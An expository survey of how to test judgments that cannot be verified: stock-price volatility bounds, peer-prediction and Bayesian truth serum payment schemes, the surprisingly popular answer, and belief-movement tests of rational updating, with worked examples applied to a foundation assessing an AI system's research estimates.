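Mankiw, Romer and Shapiro (1985), in *An Unbiased Reexamination of Stock Market Volatility*, avoided the need for a stable average by measuring distances from a deliberately simple forecast. Call it *p*°. It may use any information available at the time, and in their test it came from the current dividend. A rational price's error is uncorrelated with everything investors knew, including *p*°, so the squared distances add up:

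E[(*p*∗ − *p*°)²] = E[(*p*∗ − *p*)²] + E[(*p* − *p*°)²]

Neither term on the right can be negative, which gives two tests. The price should be closer to the target than the naive forecast is, and closer to the naive forecast than the target is. Mankiw and his co-authors found large violations of both in data for 1872–1983.

The example in the table shows why such violations can be hard to interpret. If the naive forecast is 100 every year and the terminal value is the last market price, the average squared distance from 100 is 160 for the price and only 6 for the target, so this rational price fails the test. But this is one of sixteen histories that the four price changes could have produced. Across all sixteen, the average squared distance is 800 for the price and 1,158 for the target, as the theorem requires. The rational price passes in ten of the histories. It fails in the other six,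 mostly because it happens to end where it began. It would fail Shiller's original comparison in all sixteen.

### A century of data with one outcome

Merton argued that this problem need not go away in a longer sample. He imagined a rationally priced share that pays no dividend before some distant date *T*. With the market price at *T* as the terminal value, the target for every earlier date is

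*p*∗ₜ = *p*_T / (1 + *r*)^(*T* − *t*)

A hundred years of prices then give a hundred targets, but each is the same final price discounted by a different amount. In effect, the tester has only one outcome, and it may be extreme.

Merton assumed that the percentage changes in the price were independent and had a constant variance of σ² a year. The expected difference between the two sides of each Mankiw inequality then has the right sign and grows exponentially with *T*. The standard deviation of that difference grows faster still, so in a long sample almost any result is compatible with rational pricing. One can see the scale of the problem in the squared final price. The ratio of its mean to its standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to

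*e*^(−2σ²*T*)

Merton's estimate of σ² for the American market was 0.0416. After a century, the standard deviation is about 4,100 times the mean.

Dividing one squared distance by the other, instead of subtracting, doesn't help. Merton showed that when *T* is large and the naive forecast is zero, the ratio of the price's squared distance to the target's is above one on average, for any positive discount rate and volatility. A tester who expected a ratio below one would therefore tend to find excess volatility in a rational market.

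Merton could not fully solve the case of shares that pay dividends along the way, as real shares do, but he gave reasons to think that the sampling problem would remain. Mankiw and his co-authors had themselves noted that they had not established statistical significance. Mankiw, Romer and Shapiro (1991), in *Stock Market Forecastability and Volatility*, returned to the question with tests designed to avoid the earlier statistical problems. They still rejected the model, but called the rejections "only marginal".

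Merton also worried that so many researchers were testing the same history of American share prices. If 3,000 students each toss a coin until it comes up tails, there is a better than even chance that at least one will throw twelve or more heads in a row. A researcher who hears only about that student will calculate odds of about 1 in 4,000 and conclude that the student has a talent. Because economists had run so many tests on the same data and journals preferred surprising results, the published significance levels overstated the evidence. Merton applied the same warning to the tests that had supported rationality.

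### How much do investors know?

LeRoy and Parke found a further difficulty, which LeRoy and Steigerwald explain in their 1995 survey. A tester has to decide how large a gap between the two variances would be surprising if prices were rational, and that depends on how much investors know. Investors who can foresee dividends well will move prices a great deal, while those who know little will keep prices close to a fixed multiple of current dividends. Both groups can be rational, and the theory does not specify how much investors know.

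In the earlier example of two coin tosses, the total has a variance of 2. The best forecast has a variance of 0 if the forecaster has seen neither toss, 1 if he has seen the first, and 2 if he has seen both. The gap between the variance of the total and that of the forecast can therefore be 2, 1 or 0 even when the forecaster is rational.

LeRoy and Steigerwald measured how much this matters by simulating 10,000 histories of 117 years each. They let investors see dividends up to five years ahead, and measured prices relative to dividends. In a rational market, the average gap between the variances fell from 83.2 when investors saw one year ahead to 62.5 when they saw five. Adding a small random error to each price lowered the average gap by only 1.0, so investors' knowledge affected the gap far more than did the errors the test was meant to detect.

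They next set the critical value so that the test would rarely reject a rational market whose investors saw two years ahead. When investors actually saw five years ahead, the test barely distinguished the two kinds of market, rejecting 37% of the rational ones and 39% of those with errors. With a critical value suited to five years of foresight, it rejected very few of either.

*Orthogonality tests* suffer less from this problem. Instead of the bound, they use the stricter equality that Porter and LeRoy had also tested, in which the variances of the price and its error add up to that of the target. They are named for the assumption that the price and the error are uncorrelated. In the coin example, the variances of the forecast and its error are 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0, depending on what the forecaster has seen, but they always add up to 2. Extra knowledge makes prices more variable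 and errors less variable by the same amount, so the tester can expect the two sides to be equal without knowing how well informed investors are.

Investors' knowledge can still affect how far the measured difference is from zero by chance, but the problem is much smaller. In the same simulations, one version of the test detected the pricing errors about two-thirds of the time and wrongly rejected about 5% of rational markets. A version that assumed dividends followed a random walk detected them at least 97% of the time and wrongly rejected no more than 6% of rational markets. The simulated errors lasted only one year, which made them easy to detect because the price surprises investors both when an error appears and when it disappears. When LeRoy and Parke applied their orthogonality tests to real data, they found significant excess volatility whatever they assumed about investors' information.

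The bounds that researchers had adapted to random-walk dividends are worse at detecting longer-lasting errors. West simulated a market in which fads caused 57% of the variance in price changes and took nearly four years to fade by half. Kleidon's test of one-year price changes found excess volatility in only 6 of 1,000 samples from this market. Because the test missed these fads so often, the fact that real prices had also passed it was little evidence that they were rational.

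### What volatility says about rationality

By the mid-1990s, the original comparison of variances had lost much of its credibility as a statistical test, although several of the tests that replaced it also found excess volatility. West's survey found that allowing for wandering dividends typically reduced the estimates of excess variance by a factor of about ten but still left large violations. Anghel and Caraiani (2021), in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, closely replicated Shiller's result for the Standard and Poor's index and still found strong excess volatility for 1963–2018, though a third less than in Shiller's period.

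Shiller acknowledges a possible exception. Barsky and De Long showed in 1993 that prices look more rational if the growth rate of dividends can itself change permanently. A small change in expected growth justifies a large change in price if investors believe it will last. Lewellen and Shanken show in *Estimation risk, market efficiency, and the predictability of returns* that rational prices can also violate volatility bounds while investors are learning. An economist who calculates the average growth rate from a century of data knows a figure that investors at the start of that century had to guess.

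All these later tests share Shiller's assumption of a constant discount rate. When a test rejects the model, economists cannot easily tell whether that assumption is wrong or investors are irrational, a difficulty they call the *joint-hypothesis problem*. Cochrane (1991), in *Volatility Tests and Efficient Markets*, proved that volatility tests are equivalent to regressions that use the ratio of price to dividends to forecast returns. If a high price predicts neither higher dividends nor lower returns, it must predict an even higher price later. If economists rule out such bubbles, excess volatility and predictable returns are the same phenomenon.

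Neither description explains why returns are predictable. Investors may reasonably demand a higher return in a recession, when their jobs are less secure, and this would lower prices without any mistake about dividends. Prices may also fall because investors panic. Eugene Fama argued in 1991 that volatility tests can reveal changes in expected returns but "give no help on the central issue" of whether investors have good reasons for those changes (quoted in Augenblick and Lazarus, 2022, *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*).

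Shiller treats the failure to find a convincing discount rate as evidence that noise dominates movements in the market as a whole. Interest rates, which imply that share prices should have been very high in the 1930s, work no better than the consumption-based rates he had tried with Grossman. Given Fama's point, however, the volatility tests on their own show only that the model with a constant discount rate is wrong. The case for irrationality depends on how plausible one finds the alternatives.

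Stock prices reflect the relative values of companies better than they reflect the value of the market as a whole. Shiller cites Cohen, Polk and Vuolteenaho, who attributed 75 to 80% of the variation in book-to-market ratios across companies to differences in their later profits. A judge can thus be informative about relative values even when swings in the overall level of its judgments are hard to justify.

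### Judges that affect their own yardstick

A foundation that tests an AI system's estimates faces the same joint-hypothesis problem. Suppose the system estimates the total benefits of research programmes in dollars, and its estimates fluctuate more than the foundation's model allows. The system may be overreacting, but the foundation may also have underestimated how uncertain the research is, or the system may have changed how heavily it discounts distant benefits. The failed test shows only that the system's judgment, the foundation's model, or both are wrong. To attribute the failure to the system, the foundation needs separate evidence for its model, such as a record of how benefits developed in older programmes.

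Marsh and Merton's argument applies if the estimates influence the benefits. Suppose the foundation sets each programme's budget from an average of the system's past estimates, and measures benefits by the number of patients treated, which rises with the budget. The measured benefits will then be a smoothed version of the estimates. As with the share in the table, a perfectly rational system's estimates could appear far too volatile.

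The same influence can make an unreliable system look accurate. If the foundation closes every programme that the system rates poorly, those programmes will stop treating patients and the low ratings will seem correct. The foundation could avoid both distortions by having the system rate some programmes in secret and setting their budgets without seeing the ratings. Economists could not do this with the stock market, because managers can always see the share price.

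## Paying people for reports nobody can check, 2004–2017

The economists who tested share prices took the judgments as given. Other researchers asked how to pay people so that they have a reason to report their judgments honestly, even if nobody will ever learn the right answer. Their solution is a kind of proxy resolution that uses another person's report in place of the true answer.

*Peer prediction* scores a report by how well it helps to predict other people's reports. It relies on the fact that one person's honest opinion is evidence about another's. Suppose a foundation sends a research plan to two reviewers. A reviewer who likes the plan has some reason to think it is strong, and so to expect that her colleague will like it too. If she dislikes it, she should think he is less likely to approve.

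### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays two people when their reports match. Lehmann traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two players labeled the same picture and scored if their labels agreed. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. The scheme therefore collects common knowledge and misses what only an expert knows.

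Ratings have the same problem. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) illustrates it with product reviews, but the numbers work equally well for research plans. In this example, half of all plans are strong and half are weak. Reviewers like 85% of the strong plans and 45% of the weak ones, or 65% overall. By Bayes' rule, a reviewer who likes a plan should put the chance that her colleague likes it at 0.71, and one who dislikes it should put it at 0.54. Even the reviewer who dislikes the plan thinks her colleague will probably say "good", so she will say "good" too if the foundation pays for agreement.

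### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller et al. proposed that the foundation convert each report into a forecast of the colleague's report and score that forecast with a proper scoring rule. A report of "good" becomes a forecast that the colleague will say "good" with probability 0.71, and a report of "not good" lowers that probability to 0.54. Under the logarithmic rule, which is proper like Brier's, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what the colleague said.

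Take a reviewer who dislikes the plan and expects her colleague to be honest. Her expected scores are:

- Reporting "not good": 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
- Reporting "good": 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

A reviewer who likes the plan expects a score of −0.60 if she says so and −0.66 if she denies it. Honesty by both reviewers is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by changing her behavior while the other's stays the same. In general, a reviewer who chooses a report also chooses a forecast. A proper rule gives the best expected score to the forecast she believes, which is the one attached to her honest report. The proof requires only that different opinions lead to different forecasts.

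The scores are negative, but the foundation can add a constant so that nobody loses money. It can also multiply them by enough to make reading the plan carefully worth the effort. Neither change affects the incentive to be honest.

The foundation has to know the probabilities, and the reviewers have to agree with them. Suppose one reviewer has learned that 90% of this year's plans are strong. Even if she dislikes a plan, she should put the chance that her colleague likes it at 0.73. That is much closer to 0.71 than to 0.54, so she does best to say "good". Miller and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for these beliefs before they read the plan, but have no general solution for a reviewer who has separate information about her colleague's tastes. For example, an economist who can guess what the computer scientists on a panel will think has a reason to move her verdict toward theirs.

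### When everybody says "good"

Honest reporting is only one of the equilibria. If the colleague says "good" whatever he thinks, a report of "good" scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, and a report of "not good" scores ln 0.54, or −0.62. The best response is to say "good" every time, so it is also an equilibrium for both reviewers to always say "good". They then score −0.34 on every plan without having to read any, while honest reviewers average −0.63. Always saying "not good" is a third equilibrium, but it scores −0.78, which is worse than honesty.

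Equilibria in which the reports have no connection with the plan are called *uninformative*. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that when two people give a yes-or-no opinion on a single item and report nothing else, any scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

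Miller and colleagues had foreseen collusion. With at least three reviewers, the foundation can subtract another reviewer's score from each reviewer's payment so that the payments always add up to zero. The reviewers then can't all gain by saying "good" together. But honest reviewers also earn zero on average, and they still have to read the plans. Miller and colleagues also suggested choosing each reviewer's partner at random after the reports are in, and sending suspicious patterns to an outside expert.

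### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction requires the organizer to know how people's opinions are correlated. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) distinguishes two ways around this: asking the respondents themselves, and giving each respondent many similar items. Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* of 2004 asks the respondents. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. For somebody who gives answer *k*, the score is

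ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

where

- *x*ⱼ is the share of the group that actually gives answer *j*;
- *y*ⱼ is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions for that share;
- *p*ⱼ is this person's own prediction for it.

The first term is positive if the person's answer is more common than the group predicted, so it rewards "surprisingly common" answers. The second term rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

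It isn't obvious why this should favor honesty. The reason is that each person's own opinion is part of her evidence about the group. Suppose a large group of reviewers reads one plan, with the same probabilities as before. Those who like it predict that 71% of the group will say "good", and those who dislike it predict 54%. The scores for the answers then depend on what the plan is really like:

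| Plan | Share saying "good" | Average prediction | Score for "good" | Score for "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 85% | 68% | 0.22 | −0.73 |
| Weak | 45% | 61% | −0.30 | 0.38 |

No reviewer knows which row applies. A reviewer who dislikes the plan gives the second row a 79% chance, so she expects 0.15 from an honest answer and −0.19 from a lie. A reviewer who likes the plan expects 0.04 from an honest answer and −0.34 from a lie. The reviewer who dislikes the plan does best to say so, even though she predicts that most of the group will disagree with her. If reviewers were paid for agreeing with the group, she would expect to do better by hiding her view.

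The foundation no longer needs to know any of the probabilities, but the reviewers must still share them. This assumption, called a *common prior*, means that everyone starts with the same beliefs and draws the same conclusion from the same opinion. Lehmann cites published data in which people's starting beliefs often differ widely. Researchers could check the assumption using the two answers that the serum collects, but he found no study that reported doing so.

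The original serum also needs a large group, because it compares people's predictions with the share of the group that gave each answer. If a reviewer predicts that one person in sixteen will approve a plan, a panel of five is too small to test her prediction. Later versions work with two or three people, but their rules are more complicated.

The serum also doesn't remove the temptation to collude. If all the reviewers say "good" and predict that everyone will, each of them scores zero. Honest reviewers also average zero, because the scores in the formula above add up to zero across the group.

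### Comparing agreement across items

From a single plan, the foundation cannot tell whether two reviewers agree because they both read it or because they both approve everything. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, used several items to separate the two cases. In their *multi-task* mechanism, a reviewer earns 1 if she and her colleague agree about the same plan. She loses 1 if her report on a second plan matches his report on a third. On average,

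payment = rate of agreement on the same plan − rate of agreement on different plans

In the running example, honest reviewers agree about the same plan 62.5% of the time. Their reports on two different plans match 54.5% of the time, because both say "good" fairly often. The average payment is the difference, 0.08. Reviewers who always say "good" agree every time in both comparisons and earn 1 − 1 = 0. Random guessing also earns zero on average, because a report that ignores the plan is as likely to match a report on a different plan as one on the same plan.

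Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that when people make yes-or-no judgments and do better than chance, making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more. If there is any chance that each item has a trusted reviewer who will report truthfully, honesty is essentially the only equilibrium. The organizer doesn't need to know who the trusted reviewers are.

But the payments are noisy. Each comparison yields 1, 0 or −1, and in the example a reviewer would need about 300 independent comparisons before her average was two standard errors above zero. A foundation with a dozen plans could give her the right incentive on average, but it could not tell from her score whether she had been honest.

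Grades on a scale need a further adjustment because near matches are also informative. A reader who would give an essay 4 out of 5 has more reason than usual to expect a 5 from somebody else. Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online-course platform violated the condition under which the simple subtraction keeps its strongest guarantee. Their *Correlated Agreement* mechanism counts two grades as a match if they occur together more often than chance would produce. The organizer must know these pairs or estimate them from many items. The guarantee is also weaker, because some distortions may pay the same as honesty, though no behavior pays more and ignoring the item pays less. If 4 and 5 match exactly the same grades, a reader loses nothing by reporting 4 when she thinks 5. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) therefore requires, for strict truthfulness, that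 no two answers have the same pattern of matches.

A more serious weakness is that reviewers can coordinate on something irrelevant. Suppose half the plans come from famous universities, and every reviewer reports "good" for those and "not good" for the rest. Their reports on the same plan always match, and their reports on different plans match half the time, so they earn 0.5, more than six times as much as the honest reviewers. Shnayder and colleagues credit this objection to Gao and co-authors, who recommended checking a random fraction of reports against the ground truth, which the foundation cannot do. Without such checks, the mechanism rewards any information the reviewers share, and it pays most for the information they agree on most reliably.

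### The surprisingly popular answer

The predictions collected by the truth serum are useful even if nobody is paid for them. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use them to choose the group's answer in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Their *surprisingly popular* rule picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted. The rule is designed to improve accuracy and doesn't itself give people a reason to be honest.

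Researchers asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected almost everybody to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered. As a result, "yes" received fewer votes than the group had predicted. The rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than predicted, so it chose "no". Weighting votes by confidence did not help, because the two sides were about equally confident.

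To see why this works, suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know both figures but not which applies, so their predictions fall somewhere between the two. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% say yes, which is lower than all the predictions. If it were the capital, 90% would say yes, which is higher than all of them. In both cases, the correct answer gets more votes than predicted, even though the majority says yes. Prelec and colleagues proved that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the correct answer, even when every voter is perfectly rational.

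They tested the rule on 490 items, which included questions about state capitals and general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged as malignant or not, and artworks whose prices art professionals and laypeople estimated. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most of the predicted splits were close to even.

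When professionals judged art prices, a typical one had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of them did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule corrects for this by, in effect, lowering the threshold for a high price from half of the votes to about a quarter.

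Results for future events are less impressive. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the rule with a majority vote in three preregistered studies:

| Forecasts | Group | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Top fifth on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
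| 110 US election races | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US election races | Perfect score on a knowledge quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly members of sports forums | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did slightly better among knowledgeable people, but the margins were only two to seven events. Selecting people by a quiz worked better than selecting those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, among whom the rule got only 71.8% of the races right. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat the rule in all three studies.

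A surprisingly popular answer is at best the one the group's combined evidence supports, and that evidence may be misleading. Prelec and colleagues recommend the rule for questions that nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under another policy. They could test it only on questions with known answers, so using it on the foundation's question assumes that someone in the group has the relevant evidence and knows that most others lack it.

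### Do the payments make people more truthful?

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and the experiments on them, and judged the evidence that they work to be sparse and weak. In 2014, Gao and co-authors ran the first laboratory-style test of peer prediction. Over many rounds, online workers received one of two signals and were asked to report it, with the possible payments displayed on the screen. They soon converged on dishonest reports that paid more, while workers on a fixed fee were more truthful. The design made collusion easy, and it favored the fixed fee because telling the truth took no effort. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study in which uninformative reporting did not seem to be a problem, perhaps because the many possible answers made it harder for people to coordinate.

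Experiments on the truth serum look more encouraging, but most of them did not test the formula. The researchers told participants that honest answers would maximize their score and left the scoring unexplained. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works:

- Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognized, including some invented ones. Participants who received the message claimed to recognize fewer invented names, even when the researchers paid them for each name they claimed.
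- In another of their experiments, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical. The figure was 47% with the message, close to the 44% that people gave when the donation was real.
- Barrage and Lee had students vote on donating to a public good. In a hypothetical vote 81% were in favor, compared with 66% after the message and 40% when the money was real. The message affected only women and inexperienced participants.

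These results show that people respond to being told that honesty pays. They would presumably have responded the same way if the researchers had then paid them at random. Frank and co-authors asked people to report coin tosses and dice rolls, and paid them extra for reporting certain results. Telling participants that honesty pays reduced the exaggeration, but also showing them their truth-serum scores made little further difference.

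The message that honesty maximizes the expected score may also be untrue. It holds only if the other participants are honest and the assumptions about their beliefs are correct, and researchers can't guarantee either in advance. In at least one study, honest participants did not maximize their rewards. Lehmann worries that people who discover this will stop believing researchers' instructions.

A few studies come closer to testing the effect of the payments alone. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants saw their scores after each question but received no message about honesty, and they claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on. A related multi-task scheme slightly improved peer grading in a university class and online workers' answers.

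Baillon, Peker and van der Zee ran the clearest test in 2025. They explained the rewards in full and gave no hint that honesty was best. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of colored marbles was the "true" one. They could draw a marble from it as evidence, but only after completing an unpaid task. Those whose pay depended on other people's choices did more of these tasks than those on a flat fee, but fewer than those who were betting on the right answer. Drawing more marbles made their choices more accurate, so much of the benefit came from effort, which Gao's experiment had left out. Yet when they tried the payments in a survey about breaches of infection-control guidance, participants admitted to more breaches but said they understood the task less well. In a separate study, a similar market-based scheme had no effect on truthfulness.

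The main practical objection to all these mechanisms is that people don't understand them. A payment rule cannot give people a reason to be honest if they don't see how their reports affect their rewards, and few could work that out from the truth-serum formula. Lehmann concludes that science, policy and business should not adopt the mechanisms yet, and he asks for simpler ones. But simpler mechanisms can make collusion easier. Gao's participants could see exactly what each combination of reports paid and used that knowledge to collude. Understanding matters less with language models, because training can reinforce whichever answers score well. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) does this with peer prediction.

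## Belief movement as a test of rational updating, 2017–2025

Peer prediction compares what several people say about the same thing. A foundation that relies on one AI system may have no other judge to compare it with, but it has the system's monthly reports. Augenblick and Rabin worked out how much a rational judge's reports should move over time, whatever the judge has learned.

### Movement and uncertainty reduction

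A judge who keeps changing her mind should be learning something, and a judge who is learning should become more certain on average. Two quantities turn this idea into a test:

- *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in the judge's probability, (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² + (*p*₃ − *p*₂)² + … and so on.
- *Uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and zero when *p* is 0 or 1. *Uncertainty reduction* is the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end.

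For a rational judge, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal in expectation. *Excess movement* is movement minus uncertainty reduction. When the foundation's system reported 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.65, its movement was 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125. Its uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.2275, so the reduction was −0.0175 and the excess movement was 0.03. This is not evidence of irrationality, because the equality holds only on average.

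The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from *p* to *p*′,

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

The judge already knows *p*, so 2*p* − 1 is a fixed number. By the martingale property, she expects *p* − *p*′ to be zero on average, so the whole expression is zero on average too. Adding up the steps gives the same result for a series of any length.

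The right-hand side is positive when a probability above 0.5 falls or one below 0.5 rises. Excess movement therefore measures a tendency to drift back toward 50%, where uncertainty is greatest.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the equality with a judge who watches two fair coin tosses and reports the probability that both will be heads:

| Tosses | Chance | Reports | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 5/16 |
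| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 5/16 |
| Tails first | 1/2 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and none of it remains at the end. A judge who misses the first toss and learns only the final result also passes. She moves from 0.25 to 1 a quarter of the time and to 0 otherwise, so her average movement is also 3/16. A judge can therefore ignore some evidence and still pass the test, as long as she handles the rest correctly.

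The changes in belief must be squared. If movement were the sum of the absolute changes, a rational judge who learned in tiny steps could produce an arbitrarily large total.

### Series that never resolve

The proof does not use the outcome, so the equality also holds for a stretch of reports in the middle of a series. Suppose a judge at 0.5 moves to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability. Her movement is 0.01 either way, and her uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.24.

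That example is too easy to pass, because 2*p* − 1 is zero at 0.5. A judge who always went from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass too, although she could predict her own revision. Away from 0.5, the test can detect some predictable revisions. If a judge at 0.7 moves to 0.8 or 0.6 with equal probability, her movement is 0.01, and her uncertainty also falls by 0.01 on average, from 0.21 to 0.20. If she moved to 0.6 every time, her uncertainty would rise by 0.03, and her excess movement would be 0.04.

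Uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so a rational judge's expected movement over any period is at most her initial uncertainty. For a system that starts at 0.7, that limit is 0.21, however long it reports. Augenblick and Rabin use this limit to test a single series. If a rational judge starts at 0.5, there is at most a 5% chance that her movement will exceed 2.69. For a start at 0.7, their formula gives a cutoff of about 2.48. A system that swung by 0.3 every month would pass that cutoff in the 28th month, but one that swung by 0.1 would take more than twenty years. These cutoffs are cautious, since Augenblick and Rabin's numerical work suggests that the true cutoff for a start at 0.5 is about 1.31.

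A single series of probabilities can never show that a judge moves too little. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and each day without one raises his chances slightly. If he never makes one, a rational observer's probability rises to 1 in many tiny steps, with almost no movement because the squares of those steps add up to very little.

In practice, the test pools many series, which may come from different questions. It averages the excess movement over all the one-step changes and checks whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would allow. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 in the data. If the foundation's system typically changes its reports by 0.1 a month, this requires about 300 changes, or 25 programmes followed for a year.

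### How different errors show up

Suppose a judge correctly gives a programme a 20% chance of proving worthwhile. She then sees a trial result that points the right way 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, she should move to 0.50 after a favorable result, which has a probability of 32%, and to 0.06 after an unfavorable one. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, a biased judge gives the wrong weight to the earlier odds or to the new evidence:

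posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

A rational judge has α = β = 1. *Overreaction* means that β is above 1, and *underreaction* that it is below 1. *Base-rate neglect* means that α is below 1, so the judge partly forgets what she knew before. They model *confirmation bias* as α above 1, which exaggerates her existing opinion. Setting the relevant exponent to 2 or ½ gives these results:

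| Judge | After a favorable result | After an unfavorable result | Average movement | Average uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Overreaction | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.138 | 0.098 |
| Base-rate neglect | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| Underreaction | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Confirmation bias | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.098 |

Overreaction and base-rate neglect make beliefs move too much for the uncertainty removed, while underreaction and confirmation bias make them move too little. Comparing a judge with a rational one would distinguish all four biases. For example, an overreacting judge becomes too certain, while one who neglects base rates remains too uncertain. But a tester who doesn't know what a rational judge would have done can see only whether movement exceeds or falls short of uncertainty reduction, so she can't tell which of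 the two biases in a pair caused the error.

The size of the excess movement also doesn't reliably indicate the size of the bias. In a simulation with twenty pieces of evidence followed by the answer, an overreacting judge with β = 1.25 moved 27% too much. A judge with α = 0.75, about as far from the rational value, moved 144% too much because she kept forgetting and relearning the same things.

The test can catch errors that calibration misses. A judge with extreme base-rate neglect reports only what the latest evidence suggests. Her probabilities match the observed frequencies, so she is perfectly calibrated, yet she keeps changing her mind without ever becoming more certain.

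### Noise in the reports

People round their answers, and an AI system may give slightly different numbers when asked the same question twice. Suppose each report equals the judge's rational belief plus an independent random error with variance σ². Each error affects both the change from the previous report and the change to the next one, so the errors add 2σ² to the expected movement at every step. They also lower the measured uncertainty, but by the same amount at the start and at the end, so the reduction is unaffected and the noise always looks like excess movement.

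With a typical error of 0.05, the foundation would measure an extra 0.005 of movement a month, or 0.06 a year. That is more than a quarter of the 0.21 that a rational system starting at 0.7 should move in total. The foundation could estimate σ² by asking the system the same question several times on one day, then subtract 2σ² from each monthly figure. Whether it should make this correction depends on what it wants to know, since Augenblick and Rabin point out that random fluctuation in a person's real beliefs is itself a failure of rationality.

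Random errors that accumulate may not produce excess movement. Suppose the system tosses a coin each month to decide whether to report 0.01 more or 0.01 less than the month before. Its reports then satisfy the martingale property, so the foundation would find no excess movement, even though the reports have nothing to do with the programme.

### Forecasters, an algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of data. The first came from a forecasting tournament where 3,408 volunteers gave and updated probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because it would have to cause a typical error of about 13 percentage points in reports near 50%. Each forecaster's tendency was also fairly stable over time. Among forecasters who made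 an above-average number of reports, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71.

These figures include the final jump to the true answer, which the researchers added to each series. Without it, average excess movement fell from 0.0137 to 0.0098 per change, but average uncertainty reduction fell by more than half, so excess movement rose from 20% to 32% of uncertainty reduction. The researchers could therefore detect the same fault without using any outcomes.

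The second data set came from Fangraphs, a website that estimates a baseball team's chance of winning after every play. Over 11,753 games, its probabilities moved about 7% too little. This deviation is small, but with more than 900,000 observations it is far too large to be chance. The website bases its estimates on how often teams in similar situations won in the past, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest several ways this method could go wrong. For instance, the game may have changed since those earlier seasons. The method can also leave out useful information. If teams leading 2–0 always won but teams leading 2–1 won only 75% of the time, the estimate of an algorithm that used only the current score could fall from 100% to 75%, which a rational judge's estimate could never do.

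Betfair, a British betting exchange, supplied prices for more than 286,000 sporting events. Prices moved 4.6% too much, but the excess fell to 1.2% when the researchers removed very small trades. Markets may thus cancel out some of the excess movement of individuals. However, the Betfair prices contained errors in opposite directions, which can offset each other and bring the average close to zero.

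### Why open-ended estimates escape the test

The foundation might prefer to ask how much a programme's benefits are worth in dollars. The system could then be rational even if its estimate alternated between $1 million and $99 million a hundred times, although that looks absurd.

Suppose that whenever the estimate is $1 million, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering that the programme will do $1 trillion of harm. Otherwise, the estimate rises to $99 million. The small chance of a disaster offsets the likely gain, so the expected change is roughly zero. Whenever the estimate is $99 million, there is the same chance of discovering a benefit of $1 trillion, and otherwise the estimate returns to $1 million. Over a hundred steps, there is about a 99% chance that neither discovery occurs and the foundation only sees the estimate alternate between $1 million and $99 million.

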